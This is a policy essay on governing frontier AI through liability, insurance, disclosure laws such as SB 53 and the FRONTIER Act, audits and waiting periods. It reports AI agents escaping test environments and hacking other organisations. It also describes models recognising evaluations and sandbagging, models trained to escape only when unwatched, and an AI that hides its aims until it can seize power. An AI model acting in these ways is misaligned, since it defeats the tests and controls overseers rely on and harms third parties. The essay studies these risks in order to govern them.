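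Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence law encourages a company to take precautions but, unlike strict liability, gives it no reason to do less of an activity that stays dangerous after those precautions.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, so a court would find the lab negligent for omitting it. The lab therefore pays for the precaution under both negligence and strict liability, which leaves an expected $50 million of harm a year. Under negligence, the victims bear that harm, so the lab profits from releasing a model that earns $40 million a year after the cost of the precaution.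 Under strict liability, the lab has to compensate the victims and would lose $10 million a year, so it doesn't release the model.

This matters for frontier AI because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe. A lab could follow every customary precaution and still impose a serious risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which presents a model bill for strict liability, argues that negligence is also hard to prove when the evidence is inside the lab. But Choi and colleagues point out that a lab which pays for all the harm and keeps only part of the benefit will hold back some useful products. In the example, holding back the model is a mistake if customers gain more than $10 million a year beyond what they pay.

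Existing law may leave nobody to pay for some harms. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, lawyers looked to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring such a charge under the current statute. The attorney Elimu Kajunju takes the opposite view of repeat incidents, because a company that has seen its agents hack several times can no longer say it didn't know they could.

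Civil claims look more promising. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that courts have generally treated software as the tool of whoever uses it, and that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against an AI chatbot company go ahead. It also reports that one of the biggest AI providers has rewritten its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it could leave the customer to pay the damages, even though the customer has little power to make the underlying model safer.

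### Harm too large to pay for

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Anthropic could be worth about $1.4 trillion at its planned stock market listing. Its owners can't lose more than that, so they have no financial reason to guard against any greater harm, and they would pay nothing if a catastrophe killed everyone.

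Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a harm that a company can pay for, and the accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk. The lab would then pay for running that risk before any catastrophe, after which there might be nobody left to collect the money. Tan's deposit has the same purpose, but the lab would pay it before deployment.

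Suppose releasing a model carries a 10% chance of a limited accident that does $50 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The disaster's expected cost is $10 billion. To make the lab account for that risk, a court would order it to pay $100 billion after the limited accident, because a 10% chance of paying $100 billion has the same expected cost. But if the chance of disaster were 1%, the award would have to be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil's method therefore works best when small accidents are much more likely than large ones. He also favours compulsory insurance, so that labs could pay larger awards than their own assets allow.

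American law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to extend them to labs that were merely unlucky or careless. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 2,000 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court had allowed judges to consider potential as well as actual harm, which gives Weil some legal support.

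Estimating the risk is even harder. A jury would have to decide whether the chance of disaster was 0.01% or 0.001%, which would change the award tenfold, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The prospect of a $100 billion award might also tempt labs to conceal accidents or settle quietly with the victim, when regulators badly need to know about those accidents.

Some dangerous systems might not cause small accidents. An AI that intended to seize power, and could plan for it, would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so Weil's damages would do little about that danger. They suit failures like that of OpenAI's agents, in which misbehaviour shows up early and often. Hugging Face repelled the attack, so ordinary compensation might be small, but under Weil's approach the court would also consider what a similar swarm might have done to a hospital or a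 power grid.

### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year, the annual premium must be at least $20 million. If better monitoring would halve that chance, the insurer can offer to cut the premium by $10 million, and the lab will install the monitoring if it costs less than that. The insurer can also make the monitoring a condition of cover, or refuse to insure the lab.

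Labs may not buy enough insurance voluntarily. A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster gains little from insuring the harm it could not pay for, since that payout would go to the victims. This is one reason to make insurance compulsory. The insurer then covers losses that the lab's owners would have escaped, and charges the lab for that risk through the premium.

But AI is hard to insure. The panel Keith describes heard that the technology changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Insurers normally rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from many clients cover the losses of a few. A flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of clients on the same day. Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission in November 2026 that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Athrappully,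 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The broker Aon put the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, or roughly half of Anthropic's possible market value.

Some insurers began to withdraw from covering AI risks in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that November that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from company policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The newspaper had reported in October that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Claims from a serious accident would far exceed even the higher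 figure.

Others began offering AI coverage. In April 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market for losses when an AI tool performs worse than its supplier promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits against it. These policies mainly protect businesses against commercial failures such as false answers or leaked data. They may make agents more reliable, but they give frontier labs little incentive to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

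### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant, too little for a serious accident, and suppliers were reluctant to build reactors. To get the industry started, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

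Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that the industry funds. Since 2024, each plant site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. Operators have never had to pay into the pool. The cap looks low compared with the cost of the Fukushima accident, which the Japanese government estimated in 2023 at more than 23 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

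The pool gives each owner only a weak reason to be careful with its own reactor, but it also gives each a reason to worry about everyone else's. With more than 90 reactors contributing, the owner of the one that fails pays only about 1% of the pool's share of the damage, and the other owners pay the rest. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators founded an institute that inspects plants and presses the weaker operators to improve. Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

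Cristian Trout applies the precedent to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He proposes compulsory insurance and strict but limited liability for frontier developers, covering events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it also brings back the original problem, because nobody has to pay for harm above it. Mutual inspection would also be harder than it was for power companies, which mostly served separate territories, because AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Senator Josh Hawley has opposed an antitrust exemption that would let labs cooperate more closely, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

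### Whether insurers make their clients safer

The evidence from other industries is mixed, and the most encouraging comes from underground fuel tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied what happened when Michigan ended a state fund that paid to clean up leaks, so that tank owners had to turn to private insurers. The fund had charged all owners the same, while the insurers charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%, a reduction worth over $400 million in the state over eight years by the study's estimate.

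Car insurance, by contrast, appears to have made drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used records from American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that insurance led to more road deaths. This suggests that a badly designed insurance requirement could make labs more reckless. Deaths also rose by about 6% in states that limited drivers' liability through "no-fault" laws, which supports liability as a deterrent.

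Insurers don't always try to reduce risk. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed people who sell insurance to company directors and found that these insurers did almost nothing to monitor their clients. Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison with AI. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) concluded that it had improved security less than governments had hoped. Insurers did demand stronger protections after ransomware attacks became expensive, which suggests that they learn only after heavy losses.

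Fuel tanks are numerous and similar, and they leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous. There are few frontier labs, and the most serious accident, losing control of a superintelligence, has never happened. Insurers could still learn from smaller incidents and might rely on outside evaluators to judge the remaining risks. Insurance seems more likely to reduce moderate harms, such as hacking by AI agents, than to price the risk of losing control.

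### The liability bills of 2026

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be responsible under current law. If he is right, the administration's approach depends on legislation to close that gap.

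Two federal proposals would try to close it, using different standards. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, a standard close to negligence. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that liability could be criminal as well as civil, that the bill would also cover businesses that knowingly run a reckless agent, and that federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them. Murphy says company heads would "face prison time". The threat of prison can deter an executive even if the company is bankrupt, but only if the courts would still function after the accident.

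Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further and make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. She released a draft on 7 October (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal has become law, and their sponsors will have to start again when the current Congress ends in January and unpassed bills lapse. Crowell & Moring expect bipartisan interest to create some openings in the next Congress, but say divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

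The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply strict liability only to catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them. The bill would also void contracts that shift this liability to customers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

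The thresholds exclude the small accidents that Weil's method depends on. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents labs have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. No developer could pay for the largest catastrophes, so the bill would have the most effect on disasters whose damage falls between about $1 billion and the value of the company. That range still includes a great deal of harm.

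### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate court order barring the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model, Athrappully reports. The suit rests on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order to stop unlawful business practices, but not damages. Such an order avoids the judgment-proof problem because it takes effect before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on what a company can pay.

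The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and interfering with other people's computers, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger. To bring the case, they must also show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, Boston 25 News reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which strengthens this part of the case. Persuading a judge to halt an industry because of what future models might do will be much harder. Tom's Guide reported the day after the filing that nothing had changed for the companies' products, and the court has not ordered a halt.

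State governments are asking for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to stop the company developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports the motion was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models share human values.

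OpenAI responded to Florida that AI policies should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". This argument is convenient for a defendant, but it fits Gan's finding that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. An order in the Public Citizen case would come closer to a common rule because it would cover five rivals, though it would not bind their competitors in China.

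## Mandatory testing, audits and disclosure

Courts and regulators can only punish what they find out about, and a lab knows far more about its models than outsiders do. Most of the law now in force for frontier AI is meant to narrow that gap. It requires labs to assess their models, record the results and show them to somebody else, but it usually lets labs decide what to build.

Such rules can still change what a lab does. Several frontier labs wrote safety policies before any law required them, but a lab can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, as the blogger Zvi points out about Anthropic's in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Once the law requires a lab to publish and follow its safety policy, a state can punish it for breaking that policy.

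Disclosure also gives directors a reason to act. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. A lab's directors might face a similar claim if they received an auditor's warning and ignored it. Customers could switch to another company, and an injured person could use the warning to show that the lab knew of the danger.

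The effect of disclosure on rivals is harder to predict. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is easier to sustain when each firm can quickly see what the other is doing. But disclosure also reveals how fast a lab is moving, and a competitor who learns that a lab is speeding up might well decide to hurry. For example, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

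A disclosure rule can also discourage a lab from looking for problems. A lab that runs no tests has no bad results that it must publish or that a plaintiff could use as evidence. So disclosure works better if the law also requires testing.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 uses a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

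A large developer must first publish a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do about the danger, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reason for it, within 30 days. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

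When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they cannot reassure rival developers.

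Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it wouldn't qualify on that ground, but it might qualify on another, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

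SB 53 does not prescribe particular tests or require an outside audit. A developer must follow the framework it writes and must not mislead the public about it, but the framework can be undemanding.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on developers of the same size. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

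### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model and report serious incidents.

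The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into steps. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so it must prove compliance in some other way.

Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

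| Rule | Training threshold | Outside check | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | None required | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | None required | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | 10^25 operations | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 10^26 operations | Annual audit for large developers, continuing assessment for the largest | 72 hours |

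### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that its drafters split into 11 bills.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it at release and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pass an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending must retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which can see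 unredacted records at any time.

This goes well beyond SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a lab couldn't satisfy the law with a vague framework. Labs would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. Fines of up to $1 million per violation would accrue daily.

The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this lenient standard, a verifier who shared Amodei's hopes for curing disease could approve a model with a substantial chance of causing a disaster, because benefits that large would seem to outweigh almost any risk.

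A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, supports the emergency power but finds the system behind it weak. Only about five companies are large enough to need a verifier, so no one would have to report dangers at the rest. The Secretary could ignore an incident report, and the Under Secretary would have no power to subpoena documents or investigate. In aviation, by contrast, one body collects confidential reports and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, has legal powers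 to investigate crashes. The analysis warns against relying on anything weaker than a statute. An executive order created a similar board for cybersecurity, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November rewrite would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. If the rewrite became law, a lab whose models did much of its research would have to let an auditor examine that work before any product existed.

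### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 borrows the form of these laws without their force. Leaders of six companies signed it with Trump, including Amodei, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems.
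2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The structure is sensible, and large banks use something like it. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, and it sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord may have some unintended legal effect, because a company that falsely tells the public it has independent audits could face a claim for deceiving consumers or investors.

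Federal testing before release is also voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The government kept the details of the review confidential, and in September a group of policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish them. Secret reviews may help officials prepare, but they give customers, courts and rival labs no information to act on.

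### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has continuing access inside the lab, ideally to unreleased models, internal records and staff, whereas an ordinary reviewer sees only what the lab chooses to send. The United States has a similar arrangement for nuclear power, with government inspectors working full-time at each plant.

Continuing access for evaluators matters most if labs are racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats can gain a three-month lead when its rival takes six months to find out. If an evaluator could detect the change and alert the rival within a week, the lead would shrink to half a week. This works only if the evaluator is free to tell someone outside the firm.

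Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators as part of its commitment to a slower pace. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's study of the company's speed was separate but showed why evaluators are useful. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. Anthropic then redacted much of the report. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the reasons for the speedup could help others go faster. His concern is reasonable, but Anthropic was deciding what to remove from a review of itself.

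A regulator could settle that conflict by receiving the full report itself. If one evaluator visited several labs, the regulator could also compare them. METR tried this multi-lab approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger that AI agents used inside labs might start operating outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

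### What disclosure has changed so far

AI companies have a mediocre record of keeping voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights.

SB 53 turned some of AI companies' safety promises into legal duties, so critics can now accuse a company of breaking the law, where before they could only embarrass it. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only if a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the framework's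 wording was ambiguous.

Legal risk can also make labs promise less. Anthropic now has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes alongside its voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, calls the legal document weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, SB 53 has made only the weaker document enforceable. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would help.

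Outside review has produced clearer results, though so far mostly at a lab's invitation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 records, but its search missed some. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR, before METR had examined anything. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

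Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the danger from AI automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

A review in October was harsher. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples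 missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review but allowed it to be published without redactions. This is to the company's credit, but a mandatory system shouldn't depend on a lab's willingness to publish bad news about itself. The reviewers had also seen only the internal risk report. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

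### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission can investigate AI companies without their consent. By mid-October 2026, it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, according to The Next Web, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

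Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't reach these incidents. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The attack on another company's servers did happen outside the laboratory, but nobody at either lab intended the agents to leave.

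The Commission has a stronger argument where the model was already on sale, because the exemption covers only research done before that point. It can also point to the code of practice, in which both companies promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exemption does cover the incidents, the Act will regulate finished models much more tightly than the development period, when labs first discover what a model can do.

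### Who chooses the auditor

The draft Great American AI Act had developers hire their own auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act keeps that arrangement. An auditor who depends on a lab for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' honesty can depend on who chooses, pays and checks them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. A similar fund for AI would be easy to design, since labs could pay a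 levy and the regulator could choose the auditor.

The FRONTIER Act does less than this. The government would license verifiers and could discipline them, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they remained independent. But the top tier has about five clients, so losing even one could ruin a verifier.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking donations instead of payment from labs. But it accepts free access to their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. A lab that disliked its conclusions could withdraw that access unless the law guaranteed it.

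### Tests that models recognise

Even an independent auditor needs a reliable test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. According to a warning from Anthropic, safety scores can also depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

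More seriously, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic admits that its models may do so more often than its researchers realise, and that a model might deliberately underperform in order to be released or watched less closely. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

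Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes all safe ones, so a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. The auditor would see the same pass in both cases and might report the 1% figure in good faith.

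Compulsory incident reports have a similar weakness. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a lab can report fewer incidents by training models not to escape, or by training them, perhaps unknowingly, to escape only when nobody is watching. The two look the same from outside, which is a reason to let auditors see training methods and internal records as well as test scores.

### Capable models below the threshold

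Legislators favor training thresholds because developers can calculate their compute in advance. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model learns from. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

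The gap tends to widen as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations in two years with an eighth of the compute, and avoid every duty in the American laws. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The first version of the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

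The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers as computing gets cheaper, but it leaves the government unable to respond when smaller models become dangerous. The EU's rules are more flexible because the Commission can move its threshold and designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

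Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate companies that spend a great deal on AI research, whatever the size of any one model. This would stop a leading lab from escaping the rules by training more efficiently. It would do little about a follower that spends little, like DeepSeek in 2024. Only a rule based on what a model can do would cover such a company.

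## Limits on the pace of development

No law yet limits how fast a lab can improve its models, so a lab can publish every required document, pass every audit and still double its pace. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a limit. The signatories, whose letter Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wanted that option because competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone.

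Dario Amodei went further in the first of his two essays on pacing, published on 12 September. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers could now make better use of extra time. Amodei believes that even a year or two more before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. He considers the matter urgent because progress has been much faster since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI.

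That essay asked labs in democratic countries to agree on common limits. The second, published on 30 November, outlines a law. Three of its five principles concern risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the other two concern speed. Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement and let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. He still rejects a pause, partly because of China. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that China joined.

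### Making a new model wait

Amodei proposes a waiting period to limit the pace of development. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a lab could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in Anthropic's strict sense of the term, while still allowing the more modest work that AI already does inside labs, such as writing code that filters data.

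Suppose that each new model takes 100 units of research, and that a lab has just trained model B. Its researchers complete one unit a day with the older model A, and could complete two with B. If they can use B at once, they finish the next model, C, in 50 days. If they must wait 60 days before using B, they complete 60 units with A and the remaining 40 with B, and finish C in 80 days. The 60-day wait delays C by only 30 days, because research continues with the older model.

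In general, a wait of W days delays the next model by W(1 − 1/k) days, where k is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one, as long as the wait ends before the lab finishes the next model. If B speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait delays the next model by about five days. If B makes research ten times faster, the delay is 54 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when progress is gradual and much more when it is explosive. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of Gan's figures, sees this as a political advantage, since people who doubt that AI will accelerate sharply have little reason to oppose the rule.

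The delays also add up. If every model doubles the speed of research, then without a wait C takes 50 days, the next model 25 and the one after that 12.5, so infinitely many models arrive within 100 days. With a 60-day wait, the lab has built only C by day 100 and five models by day 200. No real lab could sustain the pace without a wait, because experiments need chips and time. Still, the example fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that controls the chain reaction.

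A wait also gives the lab time to test a model before the model can sabotage research or shape its successor's aims.

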